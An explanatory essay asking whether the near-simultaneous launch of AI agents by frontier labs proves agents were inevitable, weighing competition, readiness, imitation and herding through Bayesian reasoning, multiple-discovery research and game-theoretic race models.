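# Whether the AI Labs' Simultaneous Agent Launches Show That Agents Were Inevitable

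## The wave of agent launches and the claim of inevitability

An AI agent is a product that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Between late 2024 and 2026, nearly every leading AI company launched at least one. In October 2024, Anthropic gave developers a feature for operating a computer. OpenAI launched Operator, which browses the web and runs errands such as ordering groceries, in January 2025. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, a column from that week, already called agents "a top priority at AI labs". In 2026, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that runs continuously in the background, according to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026). That October, Anthropic released a personal assistant, Claude Duet, to compete with similar ones from Meta and OpenAI, as Shao reported in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's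 personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that developers had released 24 of them, or given them major agentic updates, in 2024 and 2025.

### What an agent is and how it works

A chatbot asked for school holiday ideas returns an itinerary. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an agent would also book the day camps, craft fairs and zoo trips.

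Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance and the model fills in each one. Some of Anthropic's customers use the word "agent" for both. Staufer and colleagues use a stricter definition. To enter their index, a product had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level goal into parts (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things on a computer, and handle new and loosely worded tasks. A loose definition makes the wave of launches look bigger than it was.

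Most of these companies are frontier labs, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clear examples. Many other firms sell agents that run on a frontier lab's model.

A language model "is not, by itself, an agent", according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). It takes in text, produces text and stops. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a loop that lets it keep acting after its first answer. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) compares the model to a draft horse and the harness to the tack that ties it to the cart. By his definition, a harness needs a loop, an interface to tools, some way of managing what text the model receives, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.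 Without such a control, nobody can tell whether the agent did the work it reports.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user. The text grows with every pass and the model accepts only a limited amount, so the harness replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long.

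Harnesses may account for a good deal of the recent progress. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, became much more useful in December 2025, and Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) credits changes to the harness more than the new model Anthropic had released in November. OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness, so any rival can study it in a way that nobody can study the training of a closed model.

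The models had to improve too, since the first agents were poor. Platformer's columnist needed 15 minutes to get bananas, seltzer and raspberries into an online cart with Operator. It first searched for milk in Des Moines, although the customer was in San Francisco. On OSWorld, a test of computer use on which humans score 72.4%, Anthropic's agent scored 14.9% in October 2024, and the model behind Operator scored 38.1% three months later.

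Agents improved partly through reinforcement learning on task outcomes. The model attempts a task on an isolated computer, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring sequences of actions more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to train the model in its first cloud version of Codex, according to *Introducing Codex* (2025). *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account from the Chinese company Tencent. Training raised the share of 89 terminal tasks that Tencent's model solved from 49.4% to 64.0%, and some tasks took more than 300 tool calls. An earlier run with pass/fail scoring had never beaten the starting point, and the gain came when the team counted how many separate checks each attempt passed. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), however, pass/fail scoring was enough to raise a smaller model from about 32%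 to 42% on a multilingual coding test. Tencent's team started from Qwen, a model built by its rival Alibaba. If one company can train an agent from another company's model, it is less surprising that several had agents to sell at about the same time.

### The argument from the launches

Some people take the convergence of these companies (several of them bringing out similar products within a short period) as proof that agents had to come. The argument runs as follows:

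1. Rival frontier labs with different cultures all launched agents within about two years.
2. Companies that differ this much act alike only when something compels them.
3. So something compelled the labs to launch agents, and the obvious candidate is competition.
4. So agents were unavoidable.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. The first is close to a matter of record, allowing for disagreement over what counts as an agent, and the third follows fairly naturally from the first two. But the second is a strong claim, and everyday cases count against it. Very different people carry umbrellas on the same morning, for example, because they have all seen the same forecast. The fourth step also has a gap, since pressure from rivals might disappear if one rule bound them all at once.

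Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a closely related argument in *The future of AI is already written*. The three, who work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, write that agents able to replace human workers "will inevitably be created". Their evidence is historical. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, with no contact for over 10,000 years, both developed irrigation, currency and street grids. Kelly (2010) argued similarly in *Convergence*, citing the psychologist Dean Simonton's study of 1,546 inventions as evidence that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

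In reply, Drago's *Technocalvinism* grants that many people will notice at once what a new technology makes possible, but denies that they must all do the same thing with it. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had good roads.

The agent launches are weaker evidence for inevitability than the aluminum case. Hall and Héroult did not know of each other's work, while the labs launched in public and could watch each other. The launched products also differ from the agents that Barnett and colleagues predict. A tool that struggles to buy bananas does little to confirm their prediction that agents will automate entire jobs.

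### Profitable, necessary or inevitable

Someone who says that agents "had to happen" could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that agents were profitable, meaning that a company could expect to earn more with them than without them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) set out the reasons before the wave began. More agentic systems could do some tasks more cheaply and many tasks better, and building them would help a company attract good scientists. The claim would be false if customers would not pay enough extra for an agent to cover the cost of running it, or if agents merely took sales from the same company's chatbot. Even if the claim is true, a company could still have chosen not to build agents, as firms often pass up profitable products.

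Competitive necessity is the stronger claim that a company without agents would have lost so much to rivals that it had no real option to hold back. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains how this could happen. If a human has to approve each step of a process and the approvals take up half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, so a competitor who removes the human will pull ahead. Stratechery likewise calls the economic imperatives "impossible to resist", but it is describing the businesses that buy agents, so the claim may not apply to the labs that sell them.

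If a frontier lab stayed out of agents for a long time and still kept its customers, investors and staff, that would be strong evidence against the claim that labs had to launch them. Losses on agents would not be strong evidence against it, because a company may have to launch an unprofitable product to keep its customers. The claim about profit could therefore be false even if the claim about necessity is true.

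Inevitability is the strongest of the three claims. It holds that agents would have come under any realistic set of choices, including agreed limits or regulation. Necessity concerns what one company could do alone, while inevitability also covers what companies and governments could do together, so a person can accept necessity and reject inevitability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes competitive pressure as selecting for more autonomous AI, but still raises the question of whether companies should build useful tools instead. There are hints of the same view inside the labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that year that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He was writing about AI development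 in general, not agents, but anyone who pleads for outside limits presumably thinks that stopping alone is hard and that such limits could work.

One realistic rule or agreement that would have kept agents off the market would, in principle, refute the claim that they were inevitable. But Barnett and colleagues allow for delay. They argue that bans only postpone a technology, and that the world's restraint on human cloning proves little because only about a generation has passed. Drago objects that nothing could count against a claim in this form, because its defenders can say that any technology held back was not important enough or that its time will come. Adding a date to the claim solves most of this problem. The testable version is that agents would have been on general sale by the end of 2026 whatever the labs and governments had realistically chosen to do.

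Much of the real disagreement is over the word "realistically". In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit admits that humanity is not very coordinated at present but thinks that this could change, and that a civilization capable of acting on purpose could choose among technologies. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is more pessimistic but accepts that regulation and fear of disasters "may slow or stop" adoption. A world without agents could still have AI. Economic modelling by RAND, the research organization, compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can do people's tasks by itself.

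### Other explanations for the same launches

If the second step of the argument is wrong, something other than compulsion can make different companies act alike. There are four main candidates.

The simplest explanation is that models became good enough for agents at several companies at about the same time, and each company launched when it could. Anthropic's guide supports this explanation by linking the arrival of agents to models that had improved at planning, using tools and recovering from errors.

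A shared investor narrative is a common story among investors about where profits will come from, which leads them to reward the same strategy at many companies. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, lists excited investors and user demand among the reasons labs make their models more agentic.

Imitation means copying a particular rival's product or plan after seeing or hearing of it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (March 2026) reported that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were fast-tracking agents because of the excitement around OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

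Herding means following others' choices because they seem informed, or because it is safer to be wrong with others than alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, encouraged something like it when he said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy.

Readiness and the investor narrative are common causes, outside factors that move several companies alike without any of them copying another. Imitation and herding require companies to watch each other. All four can combine with one another and with competitive necessity, and several of them were probably present in the OpenClaw episode. Anthropic released its office agent Claude Cowork in January 2026, after OpenClaw had appeared, and the attention Cowork received drew more users to OpenClaw. By late March, Nvidia had a set of services to make OpenClaw safer, Anthropic had added a way to start Cowork tasks from a phone, and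 Perplexity was pitching itself as the more secure choice. These moves depended on capable models, but they were also a response to one visible product, and a company that copies a rival for fear of losing customers is both imitating and competing.

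## What simultaneous launches can and cannot prove

The labs would have launched agents at about the same time if competition had forced them to, but also if they were herding, copying a rival, pleasing the same investors, or all working with models that had just become good enough. Whether the launches favor one of these explanations over another depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is near 1, the observation is almost useless for choosing between them, however striking it looks.

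### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, five labs all launch agents within a year. If competition left them no choice, the probability of this outcome might be 0.8, since one lab could still run into technical trouble. If the labs were herding, it might be 0.7. If each lab decided by tossing its own coin, it would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03.

Dividing 0.8 by the coin-toss figure gives about 26, so the launches favor necessity over independent coin tosses by about 26 to 1. But dividing 0.8 by the herding figure of 0.7 gives only 1.14, so the launches are almost no help in deciding between necessity and herding.

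By Bayes' rule, a person should multiply their prior odds between two explanations by the likelihood ratio. Someone who first thought the three explanations equally likely would then give necessity 52%, herding 46% and coin tosses 2%. Nearly all of the change comes from the lower probability of coin tosses, an explanation nobody believed to begin with.

A coin toss is also an unfairly weak model of independent choice, because a lab that expects to make money from agents is more likely than not to launch them. If each of the five labs independently had a 90% chance of launching, all five would launch 59% of the time. The launches would then favor necessity by only about 1.35 to 1. So the modest claim that agents were profitable predicts the launches nearly as well as the claim that labs had no choice.

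The launches are even weaker evidence that agents were inevitable. Two people might agree that no lab could have held back alone but disagree about whether a rule binding every lab would have kept agents off the market. No such rule existed, so both should give the five launches the same probability, and more launches would not settle their disagreement.

### Why six labs can count for little more than one

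The coin-toss figure is so small because it multiplies five probabilities together, which is valid only if the five decisions are independent. If all five labs had decided by the same coin toss, they would have launched together half the time. That is 16 times as often as with separate tosses, but the launches still would not have been inevitable.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians deal with them by working out how many independent observations a set of linked ones is worth:

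n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula comes from how averaging reduces variance, a measure of random error. The average of n independent measurements has 1/n the variance of a single measurement. If the measurements are correlated, some of their errors repeat instead of canceling out, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent.

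Six labs with a correlation of r = 0.7 provide as much evidence as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent labs. Adding more labs would hardly help. A hundred would provide as much evidence as 1.42 independent labs, and no number could provide more than 1/r, or about 1.43.

The 0.7 is an illustration, not a measurement of the labs, and because the formula is about averages, it gives only a rough idea of how much weight yes-or-no decisions deserve. But correlations of this size do occur among supposedly separate AI systems. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) describes a companion study of forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, in which the models' errors had a correlation of 0.77. If that figure holds for each pair, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study measured language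 models rather than the people who run the labs, but those people do read the same research and compete for the same customers.

If agents were inevitable, that would itself lead the labs to launch them at about the same time, so a high correlation between the launches does not count against inevitability. It only means that the sixth launch adds little to the evidence from the first few.

### The reflection problem

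It would help to know what links the labs' decisions, but *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, a 1993 paper by the economist Charles Manski, explains why this is hard to find out. People in the same group often behave alike. They may be influencing one another, they may have had similar traits to begin with, or they may live in the same environment. Manski called the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image move together, and an observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell which one was causing the other to move.

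A little algebra shows why watching the outcome is not enough. Let y be the effort that a lab puts into agents, m the average effort across all labs, and z some condition that they share, such as the quality of the models available. Each lab follows this rule:

y = a + bm + cz

The number b is how strongly labs respond to one another, and c is how strongly they respond to the shared condition. Averaging over all the labs turns y into m, so m = a + bm + cz. Solving for m gives:

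m = (a + cz) / (1 − b)

An observer who sees models improve and effort rise can work out c/(1 − b), but cannot separately work out how strongly labs respond to better models (c) and to one another (b). Suppose effort rises two points for each one-point improvement in the models. The labs might be ignoring one another and responding strongly to the models (b = 0, c = 2), or responding half as strongly to the models and also copying one another (b = 0.5, c = 1). Both accounts fit the data perfectly. In the second, imitation doubles the effect of better models, so readiness and imitation would both contribute to the rise.

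Detecting imitation requires information beyond the launches themselves. Manski found that researchers cannot infer anything about peer influence unless they already know each person's reference group, the set of peers whose behavior matters to that person. For the labs, that means knowing whether Anthropic's managers were watching OpenAI, Google or some startup. Later economists have made progress with natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who a person's peers are. AI labs' rivals aren't assigned at random, but an accident can sometimes allow a similar comparison. If a leak revealed a rival's plans to one lab but not another, a difference in what the two labs did next would be some evidence of imitation.

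### Multiple discovery

The best case for treating convergence as a sign that the time was ripe comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who studied discoveries that several scientists had made independently, which he called multiples. In a 1961 paper he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, a discovery that only one person ever made is the exception that needs explaining.

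Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that the history of science contains thousands of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 by 1922. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He thought geniuses still mattered, because one genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would have made the same discoveries eventually. He also pointed out that Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all come upon the idea of multiples independently.

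The most convincing cases are those in which nobody could have copied. The chemist Henry Cavendish made many discoveries that were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. In many famous cases of multiple discovery, copying is harder to rule out. On November 11, 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the discovery of the same particle, and their papers cite each other. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass cites the one by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same idea.

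In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way, and checked the 80 most cited papers by hand. Of these, 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of the 64 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers. Only 34 came from separate teams, and all 34 mention or cite the rival work. Counting agent launches can similarly overstate the number of independent efforts, since one company can launch several agents, and several companies can sell products that run on one company's model.

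Citing a rival does not prove copying. One of the teams wrote that it had "recently" become aware of similar work, which is what an honest independent discoverer would write. Still, a reader who sees two matching papers or products cannot assume that neither team knew about the other.

Statistical evidence also suggests that simultaneous discoveries are not independent. Merton's model assumed that the number of people who make each discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events that occur at a steady rate. If discoveries had one discoverer on average, five or more people would make the same discovery in only about one in 270 cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the model on 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020, grouping papers that had displaced the same earlier work. Large groups were far too common for a Poisson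 distribution, as they were in Merton's own 264 cases and in two other collections.

Li and his coauthors conclude that multiples are not independent but that breakthroughs are still inevitable. The second conclusion is weaker than the first. Large groups could form because some problems are much riper than others or because discoverers learn from one another, and the distribution would look much the same either way. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently in 1953. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model, so the case is a poor example of independent discovery, though science might well have found the structure without them.

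Discoveries in AI may be even less independent than those in physics. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied a version of Kim and colleagues' method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Of 483,809 same-year pairs whose later influence looked similar, only 162 passed further checks, and only 4 of those were on the same topic. Huang suggests this is because AI researchers post their papers online before review, so teams that would have made parallel discoveries instead each cite the team before them.

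That explanation is compatible with ripeness. A team that drops a nearly finished project after reading a rival's paper would have made the discovery a few months later, but its work doesn't appear in the citations. The rarity of multiples in AI is therefore better evidence of how fast news travels than of whether the ideas were inevitable.

### Repeated inventions in AI design

Spiro's study, cited above for its forecasting figure, is mainly about neural network design. Spiro catalogued 14 design features that different research groups had invented three to five times in different areas of application. Spiro counted five inventions each of attention, which lets a model weight some parts of its input more than others; normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range; and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Under a stricter test, which required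 different areas of application and no shared authors, all three counts fell to four.

Spiro takes the repeated inventions as a sign that similar problems have a limited number of good solutions. The stricter test only reduces the count from five to four, but it excludes shared authors, not shared reading. People who work on language and people who work on images go to the same conferences and read the same papers, so Spiro describes the counts as upper bounds. Under the formula for linked cases, with a correlation of 0.5, five inventions are worth 1.7 independent ones and four are worth 1.6. The result therefore depends much more on the correlation, which nobody knows, than on whether the count is five or four.

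Even if the inventions were fully independent, they would show only that several labs were likely to become able to build agents at around the same time. The argument from the launches also requires that the labs had to sell them, and the history of attention and gating has no bearing on that.

### Who gets counted

Spiro's catalogue includes a design feature only if at least three groups invented it. It cannot show how often AI researchers converge, because it leaves out ideas that fewer than three groups had. The same selection bias affects evidence about the launches. The index by Staufer and colleagues, for example, includes only agents, so it is a good guide to what the products are like but cannot show what share of companies decided to launch one.

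Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose twenty companies are able to launch an agent, and each decides by tossing a coin. The probability that at least five will launch is more than 99%. The probability that all of five particular companies will launch is only 3%, but that figure applies only if the five are named before anyone knows what they will do. An observer who hears only about companies that launched may mistakenly apply it to five of them.

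The remedy is to choose the companies by a rule that does not mention agents, such as including every company whose models had reached a certain benchmark score by October 2024. Companies that did not launch an agent then count as much as those that did. The period also needs to be chosen before looking at the launch dates, because someone who picks "within two years" after seeing them is almost certain to find that the launches cluster.

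Merton recognized this limit in his own evidence. Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which were still poorly understood. If funders supported very few people to work on a problem, he warned, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". This makes Merton, the leading theorist of ripeness, awkward to cite in support of inevitability, because he believed that a policy could delay a discovery. A delay would be enough to refute the claim that agents would have been on sale by the end of 2026 whatever anyone chose.

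### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Better evidence has to be much more probable under one explanation than under the others. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) shows on a small scale where to find it, in the code and revision histories of three open-source harnesses whose designers had started from opposing philosophies. All three moved toward the same five features, but by different routes. Two of the projects arrived at a session log that the software adds to and never overwrites, one because of crashes and the other because saving its state had become inefficient, so they probably found the idea separately. The same two projects use a shared convention for files of instructions to agents, which Dai attributes to imitation. The third harness, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, loads part of another project's code.

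The three finished harnesses look similar, and only their histories show that they became so by at least three different routes. Dai chose well-known projects with public code, and acknowledges that this favors survivors. For the agent launches, the equivalent evidence would be start dates, internal plans, test results, sales and the fate of companies that stayed out.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
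|---|---|---|
| Competitive necessity | Labs without agents lose customers, staff or funding to labs that have them | A frontier lab stays out for a long time and loses little |
| Technical readiness | Each lab launches soon after its own models become good enough, whatever its rivals are doing | Labs launch agents that barely work, or sit on good ones |
| Shared investor narrative | Investors reward plans for agents before customers pay for them | Labs that need no outside money launch just as early |
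| Imitation | A lab starts work after seeing a particular rival's product, and copies its features | The lab's project began before anyone there knew of the rival's |
| Herding | Labs join in once several others have launched, despite doubts of their own | Each lab's own tests and customer research persuade it before the others move |

A lab that launches three weeks after a rival probably began work before the rival's launch, so it may not have copied the idea, though it may well have moved up its own launch in response. A project's start date is therefore better evidence about imitation than its launch date, but it is much harder to find.

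Herding is especially hard to distinguish from readiness. In an information cascade, a form of herding, each company reasonably takes earlier launches as a sign that agents work and gives less weight to its own evidence. From outside, its decision to launch looks the same as that of a company whose own tests went well.

If one frontier lab stayed out of agents for two years and kept its customers, that could outweigh all five launches. Suppose the probability of this is 0.1 under necessity and 0.5 under herding, which are also invented numbers. The observation would then favor herding by 5 to 1, while the launches favored necessity by 1.14 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, their ratios multiply, and the combined evidence would favor herding by about 4.4 to 1.

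## Models and experiments on why rivals make the same choice

Two labs can both launch even if both would rather hold back. Whether they had a real choice depends on what each stood to gain or lose.

### Two games with the same ending

Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to launch an agent without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented.

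In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a lab is to launch alone:

| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A launches | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by launching and 3 by holding back. If B launches, A gets 2 by launching and 0 by holding back. A does better by launching in either case, and so does B. Competitive necessity therefore leaves them with 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

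In the assurance game, launching alone is worth less than mutual restraint:

| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A launches | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A should launch only if it expects B to launch. Both labs holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both launching is also an equilibrium, because a lab that holds back while the other launches gets nothing.

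In this game, A does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above 2/3. If that chance is q, holding back is worth 4q to A on average, and launching is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is worth more only when q is above 2/3. A lab that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint does better on average by launching, even though both labs would most like both to hold back.

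Someone who sees only the two launches cannot tell which game the labs were playing. In the assurance game, a believable promise not to launch would have been enough to stop them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab would gain by breaking its promise, so stopping them would have required a penalty. In both games, a rule that bound the two labs would leave them better off, so neither game supports the claim that agents were inevitable.

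Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the labs choose again every quarter, and each would respond to a rival's launch by launching in every later quarter. A lab that launches while the others hold back gains 1 that quarter and loses 1 in every later quarter. It should hold back as long as it values each quarter at least half as much as the one before.

Both tables are based on the assumption that the labs would be better off if neither launched, which may be false. If customers will pay well for agents, the labs may earn more if both launch than if both hold back. In that case there is no dilemma, and the labs launched because they wanted to. People who call the situation a race tend to overlook this possibility.

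### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Some lab leaders talk as if they were in the assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause as long as all his rivals were certain to stop as well, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

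In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and then work out when two profit-seeking firms would behave this way. In their model, each firm develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the size of that risk depends only on the more advanced firm's technology.

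Each firm compares how fast further development raises its profits with the risk of disaster over the same period. If another month of work would raise profits by 5% with a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the work would raise profits by 2% with a 5% risk, the firm would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. So the same two firms can start out with a simple motive to compete and later reach a point where each would stop if it could trust the other to do the same.

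If each firm knows at once when its rival has stopped, both stop by the time the risk overtakes the gain in profit, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium in which neither firm gains by stopping alone. Faster detection does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

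A companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the assurance game. A long delay between building a capability and deploying it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

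A lab that broke a promise not to launch an agent would be easy to catch, because a product launch is public the same day. That makes restraint on launches more practical than restraint on secret research. But firms in these models hold back because they fear a disaster that would end everyone's profits, and few people feared one from the early agents, one of which took 15 minutes to put bananas in a cart. The early launches therefore look more like the low-risk case, in which each firm goes ahead whatever the other does.

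### Races to be first

A lab may also launch early to keep a rival from getting there first, which economists call preemption. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a classic model of it in 1985. Suppose an agent will be at its best in month 12, when the first lab to launch would earn 10 and the second would earn 4. Each month earlier that the first lab launches makes the product worse and reduces that lab's earnings by 1.

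Both labs would like to be first in month 12. But if A plans to launch then, B does better to launch in month 11, for a payoff of 9 instead of 4, and A then does better to launch in month 10. The labs keep moving their launches earlier until month 6, when being first is worth 4, the same as being second, and customers get a half-finished product.

Preemption makes clumsy early agents harder to interpret. A lab that launches an agent that barely works may be copying its rivals against its better judgment, or it may be shrewdly trying to claim the market before they do.

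How much rivals try to preempt each other should depend on how much they gain by being first. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 models that developers had adapted from other people's models and shared on Hugging Face. Among models with similar download counts, each additional month between the original's release and the adapted model's was associated with about 3% fewer likes. This small penalty may be an underestimate, because a late release probably reduces downloads too. Likes on a sharing site are also a poor guide to a frontier lab's revenue.

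Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a much larger penalty for not releasing new models. They used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A leading model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, and about four fifths of that loss went to rivals' newer models. Their estimates imply that a company that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

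This is strong evidence of competitive pressure, but it comes from customers who can switch models by changing one line of text. The data do not include large businesses with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. The figures also concern new models, and a lab could keep releasing those without selling its own agent.

### A model of release races

Zhang and colleagues then modeled the race itself. Two identical companies face a research frontier that advances at a constant rate. Each month, each company decides whether to release a model at the frontier, for a fixed cost, or keep its current one. Customers choose among the two companies' models and a free alternative based on how capable each is. Each company's decision depends only on how far the two current models are behind the frontier.

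In the model, the companies take turns in the lead rather than keeping level, because the estimates of demand imply that a company gains more share by moving ahead than it loses by falling equally far behind. On OpenRouter, which has three leading companies, each would have 27% of the market if all three were level. A company that moved ahead by a certain amount would rise to 46%, a gain of 19 points, while one that fell behind by the same amount would drop to 14%, a loss of 13. A company that spent half its time ahead and half behind would average 30%, compared with 27% if it always kept pace. The effect is weaker in the model's race between two companies, which have about 40% each when they are level.

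The cost of a release, shown here as a share of the market's annual revenue, determines how quickly the companies take turns. The last column shows what they would do if they colluded to maximize their joint profits.

| Cost of a release | Releases per company per year | Months from rival's release to own | Releases per company per year under collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6–0.8% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
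| 1–3% | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | 1.5–2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 1.1 |

The lead changes hands 8 to 12 times a year when releases are cheap, but only two or three times when they are expensive. At release costs between 1% and 3%, the calculation never settles, because each company's best response to the other keeps changing. The real cost may fall in this range, since Zhang and colleagues put it somewhere between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent.

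The collusion column is the most relevant to whether agents were inevitable. In this model, companies that had stopped competing would still each release between one and four AI models a year, so competition only speeds up releases, by between a tenth and a half. If the same is true of agents, rivalry may explain when the labs launched them better than it explains why they launched them at all.

The model's predicted gaps between releases do not fit the data very well. Its two companies never release in the same month, but on OpenRouter, Anthropic's leading models typically arrived one week after a rival's. Other companies released 22 leading models in about 116 weeks, or roughly one every five weeks, and the typical gap would have been closer to four weeks if Anthropic had ignored its rivals' timing. Anthropic's releases therefore seem to cluster with its rivals', although it had only eight,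 and the real market has more than two companies.

### Gan's model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

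Labs that race spend half their computing power on research and complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint value would cut the research share to 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The gap comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for waiting. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period, by at least

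r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the rate at which the lab discounts the future (0.25% a month), N is the number of labs (3), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The first term, 0.25%, is ordinary impatience. The second, 0.5%, arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The third, 7.5%, is the value of taking the prize from rivals. They total about 8.3%. Under a common rule, only the 0.25% remains, because some lab wins the prize in any case and the labs together bear all the danger.

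In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The labs also would not keep a voluntary promise to follow the rule, because each would gain by speeding up again. That makes Gan's race a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can end up in something closer to an assurance game. Much of the difference arises because Gan's labs fix their research share for the whole period, so none of them can offer to go slowly only as long as the others do.

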